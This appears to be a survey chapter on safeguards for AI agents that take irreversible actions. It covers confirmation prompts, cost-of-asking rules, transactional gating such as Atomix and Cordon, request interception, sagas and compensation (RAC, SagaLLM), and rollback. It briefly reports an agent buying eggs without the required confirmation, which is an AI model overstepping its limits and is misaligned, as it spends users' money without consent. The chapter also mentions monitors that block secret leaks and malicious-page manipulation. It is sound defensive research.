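In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the *Washington Post*, reported that Operator had spent $31 on a dozen eggs without waiting for confirmation. AARP describes the agent as having gone "rogue". A confirmation step can prevent such a purchase only if the system recognises the purchase and stops. If the same model chooses what to click and decides whether to ask, one misjudgement can lead it to make a wrong purchase without asking. A separate program that intercepts every payment would not depend on the model's judgement.

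Amazon put the user's decision earlier, before the agent starts the purchase. In "Buy for Me", a feature it was testing at the time, the user chooses a product sold by another retailer and taps a button beside it. Amazon's agent then fills in the details and handles the payment and the order. Amazon's return policy doesn't cover these purchases, so a mistake may cost more than a customer expects.

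Visa described a check similar to InferAct's. Its system would record the shopper's instructions and compare them with the purchase before the agent made it. A limit such as "one kettle, at most $40" is easier to check this way than a request for "a nice kettle".

### Prompts that people stop reading

An agent that asks the user before every action doesn't need to recognise the important ones. SeeAct, an early web agent, required the user to approve each action on real websites. Fang and colleagues object that this burdens the user too much and leaves the agent little independence.

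A checker with many false alarms has nearly the same effect. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 purchases and gets 20 of them wrong, a much lower error rate than the agent had in the WebShop test. If InferAct kept the same recall and false-alarm rate, it would flag about 16 of the wrong purchases and 577 of the right ones, so fewer than 3% of its alerts would be for real mistakes. A user who had approved thirty good purchases in a row would have good reason to approve the next one without reading it.

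In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues accounted for users' limited attention by letting the user review at most 136 of the 300 WebShop tasks in each round. False alarms counted towards that limit first. After three rounds of written feedback, InferAct had raised the agent's success rate from 30.0% to 47.7%, compared with 57.0% when the user reviewed every task.

GPT-4 Turbo simulated the user in this experiment. It was given the correct product and read every alert, so the results probably overstate what a tired person would achieve. They still show that directing the user's attention to doubtful purchases can provide a good part of the benefit of checking everything.

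The wording of the prompt should matter too, because "Allow the agent to continue?" gives the user nothing to check, while "2 kettles, $76 in total. You asked for 1" shows them the mistake. The prompt should also give the cancellation terms, because they determine how much a mistake would cost.

### When a question is worth the interruption

A simple rule is to ask when the loss that a question can be expected to prevent is greater than the cost of asking:

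$$
p \times q \times L > c .
$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the action is wrong, $q$ is the chance that the user catches the error if asked, $L$ is the loss that nobody could recover, and $c$ is the loss from interrupting the user. The values in the next examples are invented.

Suppose the agent is wrong in 2% of orders, the user catches 80% of errors when asked, and an interruption takes up 50 cents' worth of the user's time and patience. If a mistaken order would lose $76, asking prevents an average loss of $0.02 \times 0.8 \times 76$, or about $1.22, so the agent should ask. If it would lose only $5, asking saves an average of 8 cents and isn't worth the interruption. The break-even point is a loss of $31.25.

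The price of an item can be a poor guide to $L$. If the shop takes the $76 kettles back and the user pays only $8 for postage, asking first saves 13 cents, so the agent should go ahead without asking. If the agent sends a private document to the wrong person, the price is zero but the loss may be very large. The agent often can't know $L$ without reading the seller's terms, which is a good reason to read them before paying.

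The user's attention matters just as much. For the $76 loss, asking is worthwhile only if the user would catch at least about a third of the errors. Prompts can't help someone who approves everything, because their $q$ is zero. The rule also treats each question separately, although a needless prompt makes the user less likely to read later ones. Asking therefore probably does more harm than taking a few seconds of the user's time.

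A checker such as InferAct is useful in this rule because it changes $p$. With the error rates assumed above, an alert would raise the chance of a mistake from 2% to about 2.8%, and no alert would lower it to about 0.9%. For a $40 loss, the agent should then ask only after an alert, which would spare the user about four questions in ten. For a $76 loss, it should ask either way, so the checker would make no difference.

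Sometimes the agent can pay to make $L$ smaller. Suppose a flight costs $220 with no refund, or $250 with a full refund of the basic fare but not of the extra $30. Here $p$ is the chance that the user will have to give up the ticket, whether because of the agent's error or a change of plan. The refundable version pays off when

$$
p \times 220 > 30,
$$

that is, when $p$ is above about 14%. If the airline also refunded the extra $30, the threshold would be 12%.

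If the chance of an error is 2% and the user has no other reason to cancel, the refundable fare saves an average of $4.40 but costs $30 more. Using the same invented values as before, asking the user saves about $3.52 and costs 50 cents, so the agent should ask and buy the cheaper ticket. But the user can only catch mistakes that are visible when the agent asks. Asking doesn't protect against a later change of plan, so a traveller who thinks there is a 15% chance that the meeting will move should pay the extra $30.

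## Holding effects back until the task is ready to commit

Asking the user before clicking "Place order" protects a single purchase, but some tasks consist of several actions that are only useful together. A traveller who needs a flight, a hotel room and a rental car has little use for the room if the flight is full. If the agent has already emailed the travel dates to the traveller's family, it can't take the email back.

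Gating means holding an action back until a stated condition is met. When the agent asks to send an email, the software records the request and reports that the email is queued. It sends the email only at the commit, when the whole group of actions has passed its checks. If a check fails, the software deletes the request, and there is nothing to undo because the email was never sent.

### Booking a trip with Atomix

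Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, describe a gating system for agents that call software tools, such as `reserve_hotel` or `send_email`. Every call passes through an adapter, a short piece of code that a developer writes for each tool. The adapter lists what the tool reads or changes and how far its effect can be undone. Actions that should succeed or fail together form a transaction. A trip booking works like this:

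1. The agent reserves a flight, a hotel room and a car. Atomix makes each reservation at once, because it can cancel them later, and the agent receives the real confirmations.
2. The agent asks to send a confirmation email. Atomix holds the request and returns a placeholder reply saying that the email is in the queue.
3. Once no tool call is still running, the orchestrator (the software that coordinates the agent's steps) seals the transaction. If the agent tries to add anything after that, Atomix aborts the whole transaction.
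4. Atomix checks whether the transaction may commit.
5. If it may, Atomix sends the email and accepts the reservations as final. If it may not, or if an earlier step such as the flight reservation has failed, Atomix cancels the reservations it has made, in reverse order, and drops the email.

The class that the developer gives each effect determines how Atomix treats it.

| Effect class | Example | When it happens | What an abort does |
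|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Changing a database row | At once | Reverses the change |
| Reversible with cost | Making a refundable booking | At once | Cancels it, perhaps for a fee |
| Bufferable | Writing a local file | At the commit | Drops the request |
| Irreversible, gated | Sending an email or a bank transfer | At the commit | Drops the request |

Atomix doesn't hide the reservations while the transaction is open. The hotel receives a real booking and might turn another guest away because of it. Mohammadi and colleagues accept this so that Atomix can work with hotels and airlines that have not changed their systems.

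### When a transaction may commit

Several agents may be working on the same trip, so Atomix also has to make sure that none of them can still change something on which the email depends. It gives each piece of work a number, called an epoch, from a counter that only goes up. A sealed transaction $T$ may commit only when

$$
\mathrm{frontier}(r) \ge e(T) \quad \text{for every } r \in \mathcal{R}(T).
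$$

Here $\mathcal{R}(T)$ is the set of resources, such as a hotel reservation, that $T$ has read or may change. The number $e(T)$ is the highest epoch among $T$'s recorded reads and effects, which is roughly $T$'s place in the queue. $\mathrm{frontier}(r)$ shows how far work on resource $r$ is complete. If it is 12, every transaction numbered below 12 that touches $r$ has committed or aborted.

Suppose the trip has number 12, and another agent, working under number 9, is still changing the dates of a hotel reservation that both travellers share. The frontier for that reservation can't move past 9, so the email waits. When the other agent finishes, the orchestrator moves the frontier to 12 and the trip satisfies the rule. Atomix then checks whether anything the trip's agent read has changed. If the hotel dates have changed, it aborts the trip and tries again with the new dates, so the family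 doesn't receive the old ones.

This rule will rarely make an agent that shops alone wait. It also covers only work that passes through Atomix. Another customer's order goes straight to the shop, so the rule can't show whether that customer is about to buy the last kettle.

Atomix doesn't check whether the agent's actions are sensible. In a test with 22 invalid transactions, it committed all 22. It stopped all of them when Mohammadi and colleagues added their own check, which Atomix runs just before the commit. Without such a check, Atomix would hold an order for two kettles, find no conflict with other work and then place it, even if the user wanted only one. A developer could use the check to enforce a price limit or compare the order with the user's request.

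### Tests with failing tools and unwanted emails

Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on τ-bench retail, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer requests for a simulated shop. They made tool calls fail at random. In some failures, the action took effect but the reply was lost, as when a browser times out just after an order has gone through. A task counted as a clean success only if the agent completed it without leaving duplicates or half-finished changes.

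In a separate test, the agent tried to send emails that should never go out. It made 100 attempts for each of five reasons to abort: a failed tool, a timeout, outdated information, a veto by the final check, and an alternative plan the agent had dropped. The table compares Atomix with some of the other methods, all of which Mohammadi and colleagues rebuilt in their own test software.

| Method | Clean successes, 10% faults | Clean successes, 30% faults | Unwanted emails sent, of 500 |
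|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 73% | 57% | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay | 63% | 53% | 200 |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 40% | 3% | 0 |
| Compensation after a failure | 37% | 7% | 400 |
| No transactions | 27% | 0% | 500 |

Each success rate comes from 30 tasks. At the 30% fault rate, Atomix finished 17 cleanly and checkpoint replay, which restores the workflow's saved state and runs the steps again, finished 16. All the other methods, including three that the table leaves out, cleanly finished between 0% and 7% of the tasks. A one-task difference is not evidence that Atomix recovers better than checkpoint replay. A larger comparison at the 10% rate was also inconclusive, with 67 clean successes for Atomix and 61 for checkpoint replay in 114 runs each.

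The email test gives a stronger reason to hold effects back. Checkpoint replay sent unwanted emails when a tool failed or timed out, because rerunning the steps sent the message again. Compensation failed for four of the five reasons, since nothing can unsend an email. Atomix sent none of the 500 unwanted emails. It also sent all 500 emails in a matching test where they should go out, so it wasn't just blocking every email.

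This result depends on correct labels. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately gave the email the wrong effect class, 300 of the 500 unwanted messages went out. An adapter that listed too many resources only made agents wait longer, but one that listed too few let conflicting changes through in 66 of 200 trials.

Some failures remain even with perfect labels. If a transaction includes two irreversible actions, such as buying non-refundable tickets from two companies, Atomix has to release them one after the other, so the first purchase can go through while the second keeps failing. In that case, Atomix stops and records which action succeeded. Only the ticket companies could prevent this outcome, by agreeing to a shared commit.

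### What to check before the release

*Cordon* also holds back outside effects, in a list called an effect outbox, and checks their content more closely. While the agent works, Cordon writes file changes to a separate view of the workspace and records which earlier results went into each new result. Before the commit, it examines the pending changes and messages together, along with the sources of their information and the agent's permissions.

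Its main example is an agent that investigates a computer outage. The agent reads logs that contain a secret access key, summarises them, and prepares a message to colleagues on Slack, a workplace chat service. Each step is normal by itself, but Cordon can block the message because its records connect the secret in the logs to the summary and the summary to the message. A filter that searched the message for the exact key might miss a reworded version.

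The evaluation used 45 workflows that each included a harmful effect, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files. An ordinary agent caused the harm in all 45. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 beforehand and detected another 5 only afterwards. Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers built these workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon's rules cover. The result therefore shows that Cordon can enforce its rules across several steps, but not that the rules cover most of what goes wrong in practice.

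Cordon's checks also lengthened the average task from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when a reviewer approved every risky action. When the reviewer rejected them, the average fell to 23.6 seconds because the agent stopped early. On harmless tasks from τ-bench, the success rate was 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without, a difference the researchers attributed to chance.

Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, are more concerned with whether the agent's work is correct. Their data analysis system divides a task into short cycles. In each cycle, the agent explores the data and writes and runs code, and the result must pass a check before the next cycle can use it. If the check fails, the system keeps the attempt out of the agent's memory and workspace and retries up to twice.

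The check looks for program errors, asks a language model to review the work, and tests whether the agent's decisions rest on what it found. For this last test, a small language model measures its confidence in a piece of the agent's code as

$$
\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right),
$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the $i$-th one. It does this once with the evidence from the exploration and once without. Suppose the code keeps only records from 2019. If the model finds that choice about equally likely with and without the evidence, the agent may have guessed the year, and the system tries again. A shopping agent might use a similar test to notice that nothing in the user's request supports a quantity of two.

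On the 104 data tasks of KramaBench, the system scored 74.6%, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code running on the same model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. With the stronger GLM-5.2, the scores were closer, at 77.4% and 74.2%. Keeping failed attempts away from later steps seems to matter. In one of the six subject areas, the score fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when Sun and colleagues let failed attempts stay in the workspace and memory. But the tasks only involve analysing files, so they don't test how the system would handle sending an email or placing an order.

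### Finding the request behind a click

These systems rely on a description, written in advance, of what `send_email` does. A browser click has no such description. A click at the same place on the screen may open a photo on one page and buy a sofa on another. Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on WebArena's copies of websites, but their adapter for these sites had no general way to reverse a click.

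*ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) looks at the HTTP request that the browser sends after the click. Unlike WebOperator, it considers the request's address as well as its method, which separates "Add to basket" from "Place order". It identifies three of Amazon's requests this way: a GET request to the basket page views the basket, a POST request to the basket address changes it, and a POST request to an address ending in `place-order` buys what is in the basket.

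The ceLLMate paper proposes that each site publish an "agent sitemap", a file that lists requests, such as placing an order, and explains what they mean. Software in the browser could then apply rules such as "the agent may place an order only if the total is at most $50". ceLLMate was designed to stop malicious web pages from misleading an agent, so it allows or blocks each request immediately rather than holding it. But a gate could intercept the order at the same point and hold it until the task is ready to commit.

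Even a simple price limit takes some care to enforce, because Amazon shows the total on the checkout page but doesn't include it in the order request. ceLLMate therefore has to read the total from the page and store it until the request goes out. If the agent changes the quantity and orders before the page has updated, the stored total may be wrong. ceLLMate reduces this risk by slowing down rapid actions. It can also count orders, because otherwise an agent with a $50 limit could place two $49 orders.

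The larger problem is getting the sitemaps. Meng and colleagues wrote one by hand for 51 operations on GitLab, which hosts software projects and makes its own code public. An outsider would find it harder to write one for a shop that keeps its code private. Where a sitemap is missing or wrong, ceLLMate gives no more protection than an ordinary browser. A stricter gate could hold every request it didn't recognise, but these would include many harmless ones, such as reports to a statistics service.

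*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a browser can block the request that submits an order or form on a real site if somebody identifies that request first. The benchmark has 153 everyday tasks, including purchases and job applications, on 144 live websites. For each task, a person first went through all the steps and marked the final request. When an agent later triggers the same request, the software records its contents and blocks it. Everything before that point happens on the real site.

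In the human test runs, the software blocked the marked request every time and never blocked ordinary navigation. This is good evidence that the method works for tasks with one known final request. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks with several irreversible steps in a row and tasks with real payments they couldn't safely intercept. The method also requires that someone has already completed the same task on the same site, which a user visiting a new shop can't expect.

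The recorded request is useful for checking an order because it contains what the agent was about to submit. ClawBench uses a language model to compare the agent's run and recorded request with those of a person who did the task first. The model's verdicts agreed with a human reviewer's in 93% of one agent's runs and 85% of another's. A shopping agent would usually have only the user's instructions to compare the order with, which makes the judgement harder.

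Unlike ClawBench, a gate for real purchases would have to release blocked requests, and by the time it does, the site may have logged the user out or emptied the basket. Stopping before the agent clicks is usually simpler, because many sites already provide a place to wait.

### Baskets, drafts and reservations

Websites had ways to hold an action back until the user commits long before web agents existed, because people also want to be able to change their minds. These mechanisms differ in what happens if the agent crashes or fails to return.

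| Gate | What it holds back | What releases it | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basket | The order | Checking out | There is no order |
| Order-review page | The order | Pressing "Place order" | There is no order |
| Email draft | The message | Pressing "Send" | The message stays a draft |
| Delayed sending | A message the user has already sent | A timer | The message goes out |
| Temporary reservation | The final booking | Confirming it | The reservation expires |

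A basket groups products from one shop much as a transaction groups actions, so the agent can check the whole purchase before committing to any of it. If the user needs a tent and a sleeping bag for the same weekend and the shop has no sleeping bags left, the agent can decide not to buy the tent.

The order-review page is the best place for the final check, since it usually shows the quantities, delivery charge and total together. The agent's software could let the agent click freely up to this page and require a separate check before it clicks "Place order". But some shops have a button that buys a product directly from the product page, and an agent that relies on the review page has to avoid such buttons.

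Delaying a message is less safe than saving it as a draft, because a delayed message goes out unless it is cancelled. If a mail program waits ten seconds before sending and the agent's check takes fifteen, the check finishes too late. A message scheduled for the next morning leaves more time, but it still goes out if the agent crashes overnight, whereas a draft would stay unsent until the agent acted again.

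Unlike a basket, temporary reservations work across several companies. In a scheme called try-confirm-cancel, each company first sets something aside, and the customer later confirms or cancels it. Suppose an airline can hold a seat until 18:00 and a hotel can hold a room until 20:00. If both holds succeed, the agent confirms both before 18:00. If the hotel is full, the agent cancels the seat or lets the hold expire. Neither hold is a purchase yet, unlike the refundable bookings in the Atomix example. Card payments have a similar stage, in which the bank sets money aside before the seller collects it.

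Like Atomix, try-confirm-cancel let through none of the 500 unwanted messages in the email test. Setting it up took about 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. In another test, Mohammadi and colleagues set it up only for a database, and it let through an email from every plan that the agent had dropped.

The method works only if every company offers a hold, and an agent can't create one on a site that sells tickets outright. Even with holds, the airline might confirm the booking and the hotel might then decline the user's card. When only one of two companies offers free cancellation, the agent should book with that company first. If it books the refundable hotel and then finds that the non-refundable flight has sold out, it can cancel the hotel. If it books the flight first, the user could be left with a flight and nowhere to stay.

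### What can change during the wait

Most shops don't reserve the contents of a basket, so a kettle that was in stock when the agent checked at 10:00 may be sold out or cost more by the time it places the order at 10:20. The simplest remedy is to check again just before ordering, but the agent then has to decide which changes matter.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of making this decision. Agents proposed operations on computer systems, such as restarting a job or deleting a file, and something changed before the action was taken. One method blocked the action if the relevant record had changed at all. Another checked only whether the conditions that made the action safe still held. In an online shop, the first method would block an order for one kettle because the stock had fallen from 40 to 39, while the second would allow it as long as a kettle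 was available at an acceptable price.

In a scripted test on a real database, both methods prevented every unsafe action that the listed conditions covered. But among 1,600 harmless changes, the first method blocked the action in 80% of cases and the second in none. For a shopping agent, this suggests writing down the conditions of the purchase, such as "one kettle, at most $40 including delivery, by Friday", and checking them again at the end.

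The conditions have to be complete. Zheng and colleagues also tested five dangers that their conditions didn't mention, and the second method missed all five. If the user's conditions leave out the delivery date, the agent may buy a kettle at the right price that arrives three weeks late.

The software should also store what the agent saw. In one variant of the first method, the model had to supply the version number of the record it had read, and the database accepted the action if that number matched the current one. This let through unsafe actions in 4.9% of cases, mainly because one small model, Phi-4-mini, often supplied a different number from the one it was shown. When the software stored the number instead, no unsafe action got through. Likewise, the software should take a price limit from the user's original words and the current price from the page, rather than rely on the model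 to copy them correctly.

A web agent still can't make the check and the purchase a single step. The database in these tests checked the conditions in the same operation that made the change, so nothing could happen in between. A web agent reads the page and then clicks, and the price could change in the second between the two. When Zheng and colleagues forced a change into this gap, checking first led to unsafe actions in 45.5% of cases, the same rate as not checking. They arranged this as a worst case, and prices in a real shop rarely change at that moment. A shop could close the gap by accepting a condition with the order, such as a maximum total, and rejecting the order if the total had gone above it.

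Waiting can also hold up other work. If an agent in Atomix hangs while it is changing a shared reservation, every later transaction on that reservation has to wait until the orchestrator gives up on the agent.

### When the next step needs a real answer

A gate that holds back a confirmation email can give the agent a placeholder reply, because no later step in the task depends on the mail server's response. A purchase, however, often returns information that later steps need. If the user wants the agent to buy a printer and then register its warranty, the registration form may require the order number. The shop creates that number only when it receives the order, so holding back the order also stops the registration.

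*ShellVis* (2026) describes a tool for trying out command-line programs safely. The tool can simulate changes to files, but requests to other computers raise the same problem, because no program can predict in general how an unknown server will reply. The paper proposes holding the request and letting the user type in the reply they expect, so that the program can continue.

The agent can use an expected reply to test whether the later steps would work, but it shouldn't act on that reply outside the test. If it registered the warranty with an invented order number, the manufacturer would have a false record even if the agent later dropped the purchase. Similarly, an agent that books a technician for Thursday because it expects the printer to arrive that day may have to move the appointment once the shop gives the real date.

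Atomix avoids this problem for the trip by making the reservations immediately. The agent needs the flight's real arrival time to choose when to collect the car, and it can cancel the flight if the rest of the plan fails. If the agent can't cancel a purchase, the best it can do is finish everything that doesn't depend on the order, place the order, and leave the warranty and the technician until the shop has replied.

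## Cancelling and repairing after the fact

Atomix can drop an email that is still in its queue, but an agent that has already placed the wrong order has to take new actions to correct it, such as cancelling the order and buying the right product. Each of those actions can go wrong too. In the 1980s, database researchers developed a way to organise such corrections, and several agent systems now build on it.

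### Sagas

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* that a single database transaction kept open throughout a long task can slow down everyone else who needs the same records, or force one rollback after another. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, which splits a long task into smaller transactions. Each becomes final as soon as it finishes and has a compensating action that can offset it later.

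If the steps are $T_1$ to $T_n$ and their compensating actions are $C_1$ to $C_n$, a saga should end in one of two ways:

$$
T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_n \qquad \text{or} \qquad T_1, \ldots, T_j,\; C_j, \ldots, C_1 .
$$

Either every step succeeds, or one fails and the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order, as Atomix does with its reservations.

Undoing steps in reverse order matters when a later step depends on an earlier one. For example, an agent might buy a dishwasher and then book the shop's installer under the same order number. If it cancels the dishwasher first, the shop may close the order page the agent needs to cancel the installer.

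A saga guarantees less than a single transaction. As with Atomix's reservations, outsiders can see and act on the completed steps before the whole task has succeeded. A saga also depends on its compensating actions working. A company that controls all the databases involved can usually repeat a failed compensation until it succeeds, but an agent can't make a shop accept a cancellation.

### Who chooses the compensating action

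A programmer who writes a saga knows the steps in advance, but a language-model agent often picks its next step while the task is running. The system therefore has to work out which action would offset each completed one and what inputs that action needs. To offset a flight booking, for example, it might need a tool called `cancel_flight` and the booking reference.

SagaLLM, which Edward Chang and Longling Geng published in 2025, plans the whole task first. As Perera and colleagues describe it, a language model writes and refines a plan, a person approves it, and the model then turns it into a program. As each step finishes, the program puts its compensating action on a stack. After a failure, the program runs these actions in reverse order, starting with the most recent. The model can make mistakes in choosing the compensating actions, finding their inputs or writing the code that connects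 them.

RAC leaves more of the work to ordinary software. It adds a recovery layer to an existing agent by intercepting the agent's tool calls:

1. RAC writes the tool's name and inputs to a log, runs the tool and records the result.
2. If the call fails, RAC uses error codes and a language model to judge whether the fault is temporary. If it is, RAC waits and tries again.
3. If that doesn't help, a language model looks for another tool that could do the same job.
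4. If that fails as well, RAC reconstructs the order of the completed calls from the log and compensates for them in reverse.
5. RAC adds a summary of the failure and the rollback to the agent's context, and the agent continues from there.

The summary keeps the agent from continuing as if nothing had failed. In one of Perera and colleagues' examples, an agent changes a customer's flight and hotel, and a later step charges a fee for the change. If the hotel change fails, RAC restores the original flight. The agent then reads in the summary that the change did not go through and can skip the fee.

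RAC looks for compensating actions in the developer's settings and in the tools' descriptions. A tool's maker can add a line such as `"x-compensation-tool": "cancel_flight"` to a description that follows the Model Context Protocol. RAC uses a language model only if it finds nothing in either place. The table shows how much each system relies on a model.

| Decision | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|
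| Which steps to take | Language model, in a plan for the whole task | The agent, often one step at a time |
| Which action offsets a step | Language model | Developer or tool maker, otherwise a language model |
| Which inputs that action needs | Language model | Developer, otherwise a language model |
| In which order to compensate | A stack in the program that the model wrote | Fixed software that reads the log |

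If RAC finds no compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because a harmless call, such as printing text on the screen, would otherwise cause an error. But the rule also covers a tool that sends emails, so RAC could finish a rollback without addressing a message that someone has already read. *POLAR* errs toward caution, giving the lowest possible score to actions that affect an outside party. This seems the better default for purchases.

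RAC also rolls back everything it has logged. If an agent has booked a flight and then a hotel but can't get a rental car, RAC cancels the hotel and then the flight, even if the traveller would have been happy to take a taxi. Perera and colleagues leave partial rollback to future work. In their published pseudocode, a failed compensation ends the rollback and sends the user an error report, so if the hotel refused to cancel, the flight would stay booked.

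### How well these systems recover

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM and a plain LangGraph agent on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks, and made some tool calls fail. All three systems ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In most tests, a language model chose RAC's compensating actions and their inputs, so the results mainly cover the RAC option that relies most on the model.

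| Result on τ²-bench | Plain agent | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, success | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| Shop, success | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Telecoms company, success | 45% | 100% | 99% |
| Telecoms company, request fully completed | 1% | 2% | 99% |

A run counts as a success if the agent either completes the request or declines it without leaving side effects. SagaLLM's perfect score for the telecoms company therefore comes almost entirely from declining. That is better than leaving half-finished changes, but the customers would still have needed to find help elsewhere. Only the telecoms tasks have an official completion rate for all three systems.

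On five planning problems from another benchmark, REALM-Bench, RAC used between 9,000 and 33,000 tokens per problem, and SagaLLM used between 52,000 and 250,000. Both solved nearly all of the problems, although RAC's result on one of them is three successes out of three in one of the paper's tables and one out of three in another.

In the test most relevant to web purchases, the agent had to book flights for three people one after another. The third booking always failed, and the agent then had to cancel the first two. RAC managed this in two of three runs and SagaLLM in one. The plain agent never did, even with detailed instructions on how to recover. When Perera and colleagues switched to the stronger model GPT-5.4, every system failed in all three runs, which they attribute to hallucination. Three runs per setting are too few to rank the systems, but the failures show that cancelling two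 bookings in a row can still be too difficult.

SagaLLM sometimes carried out far more compensations than it needed to. Perera and colleagues removed the limits on tokens and planning rounds in a scheduling problem where a machine broke down permanently. SagaLLM went through ten rounds of planning, carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations and used five million tokens before giving up. This only wastes computing time in a simulation, but a real airline would probably block the account long before it reached that many compensations.

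The comparison between RAC and SagaLLM needs some caution because Perera and colleagues, who ran it, also built RAC. They couldn't get SagaLLM's published code to run and got no reply from its creators, so they repaired it themselves. The original system might have done better than the repaired version.

A more basic limit of all these tests is that they start from a failure the software can detect, such as a rejected booking or a broken machine. When an agent buys the wrong product, every step succeeds. The shop accepts the order, the bank approves the payment, and nothing in the log indicates a need for compensation. RAC lets developers add prompts to check for errors of meaning, but this relies on a language model to detect the mistake.

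### Replacing a wrong order

The following example begins after someone has noticed. The prices and terms are invented.

A user asks a web agent to send a 16-inch children's bicycle to a niece. It costs $180, and a single-use 10% voucher brings the price down to $162. The agent orders the 20-inch version, which costs the same. The shop emails the niece's parents that a 20-inch bicycle is on its way. Half an hour later, the user sees the confirmation and tells the agent to fix the mistake.

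1. The agent finds the order. It compares the order number, product and time with its own record, because the account may contain an older order for a similar bicycle.
2. It reads the cancellation terms before clicking anything. This shop cancels for free in the first fifteen minutes and for $6 after that, until the parcel leaves the warehouse. It doesn't reissue used voucher codes. The agent also checks that the 16-inch bicycle is in stock, and whether the shop can simply change the size on the existing order.
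3. The shop can't change the size, so the agent tells the user what a cancellation will cost. When the user agrees, it cancels.
4. It verifies the cancellation by reloading the order page and looking for the status "Cancelled" and a refund amount.
5. Only then does it order the 16-inch bicycle, after checking the size in the basket against the user's original request.

| Step | How it can fail | What the user may be left with |
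|---|---|---|
| Find the order | The agent opens an older order for a similar bicycle | The wrong bicycle, and a cancelled order that was correct |
| Read the terms | It reads the rules for returns instead of cancellations | An unexpected fee or a missed deadline |
| Cancel | The parcel has just left, or the click only opened a confirmation window | The wrong bicycle, which someone has to send back |
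| Verify | The agent mistakes "Cancellation requested" for "Cancelled" | Two bicycles, if it reorders and the shop then refuses |
| Reorder | The right size has sold out, or the agent misreads the size again | No bicycle, or a second wrong one |

If everything works, the shop refunds $156 of the $162, and the new order costs the full $180. The user has then paid $186 in total, which is $24 more than if the agent had ordered correctly the first time. The cancellation fee accounts for $6 of the difference and the lost discount for $18. Until the refund arrives, the card carries both charges, $342 altogether. The user's legal rights may be better than the shop's terms, but the agent would still have to claim them.

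Agents are most likely to rush verification, because the page after a click often suggests that the action worked. Yang and colleagues point out that a booking screen with a new date doesn't prove that the airline's systems have processed a refund. An agent can be more certain by checking a second source, such as the cancellation email, and looking for the refund a few days later. If it ends the task as soon as the button it clicked disappears, it's possible that nobody will check whether the money came back.

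Waiting for the cancellation before reordering is also risky, because another customer may buy the last 16-inch bicycle in the meantime. If stock is low and the shop lets buyers return bicycles for free, the agent could sensibly place the new order first. At worst, the user would then have two bicycles for a week instead of none. This is a decision for the user, because it depends on how soon the niece's birthday is.

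The email to the parents is harder to deal with because they have read it and may have told the niece. The agent can send a correction, but if it follows a strict saga, which undoes steps in reverse, it will send the correction too early. The email went out after the order, so the correction would go out before the agent knows whether the shop will cancel. If the shop refuses, the correction is wrong too, and the agent has to send another. For messages to people, it is usually better to wait until the outcome is certain and send a single message.

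### Showing what a rollback will leave behind

*Always-On Agents* found that few published agent systems offer any rollback. TaskVM, a prototype built by Yang and colleagues, offers rollback and shows the user beforehand what it can't reverse.

For each part of a task, TaskVM displays the value the user wants, the facts that must not change, and what the applications currently show. It classifies each completed action as reversible, compensatable or irreversible, much as Zhai and colleagues do.

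When the user asks for a rollback, TaskVM uses its log of completed actions to prepare steps that would offset them. A preview lists what TaskVM can restore and marks the effects it can't offset automatically. If the user goes ahead, the agent carries out the steps with ordinary clicks and typing in the applications. A separate call to the model then checks new screenshots to see whether the repair worked, rather than leaving that judgment to the agent. In the bicycle example, such a preview could list the order as something to cancel and the parents' email as something that will remain.

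The labels don't always reflect what the user can recover. TaskVM treats a completed payment as irreversible, but a shop can still refund it. A user who trusts the label might not ask for a refund that the seller would have given.

Yang and colleagues tested TaskVM on 36 tasks in simulated applications, with GPT-5.6 Sol in every role. TaskVM met all the requirements in 21 tasks, compared with 18 for an agent that acted directly on the screen and 17 for one that wrote a plan first. TaskVM restored an earlier state in 4 of the 6 trials that required it. The other two agents had no rollback function and failed all such trials, 3 for the agent that acted directly and 5 for the one that planned first. TaskVM took about 2.2 times as long as the agent that acted directly.

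In a separate set of 18 harder tests, the only failure was a rollback. It failed because of a timing conflict between a signing window and the click that should have confirmed the repair. Yang and colleagues had not fixed the conflict when they published.

In a user study, 37 people supervised an agent, once with TaskVM and once through a chat window. With TaskVM, 11 people used rollback a total of 17 times, mostly in tasks that didn't call for it. With the chat window, two people used it a total of four times. Participants rated their control over recovery at 5.6 out of 7 with TaskVM and 4.6 with the chat window. But the agent's actions were prerecorded, and participants' own corrections had worked by the end of the task in 18 of 35 scored cases with each interface. The study shows that people want a rollback button and feel safer with one, but not that they repair more mistakes.

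### Do agents notice their own mistakes?

In the bicycle example, the user spotted the wrong size. An agent working alone would have to notice the mistake itself, ideally within the fifteen minutes when cancelling was free. Three studies from 2026 tested computer-use agents, which operate desktop programs as well as websites, by placing them partway through a task after something had gone wrong.

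In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced errors into agents' runs. They started with runs in which an agent had completed a task, and kept only those that succeeded every time they replayed the actions. They then went back to a point partway through each run and let a second policy steer it off course. The agent being tested had up to ten steps to return to that point. To check whether it had, they compared the screen with the earlier one and replayed the rest of the original actions. If these still completed the task, the agent had restored everything that mattered to it, including settings that a screenshot doesn't show.

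In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used mistakes that agents had made themselves. Experts went through failed runs from twelve agents, found the action that caused each failure and corrected any unrelated mistakes before it. This produced GUI-RobustEval, a set of 1,216 test cases in which an agent takes over at a point up to five steps after the error. Any method of recovery counts if the agent completes the task.

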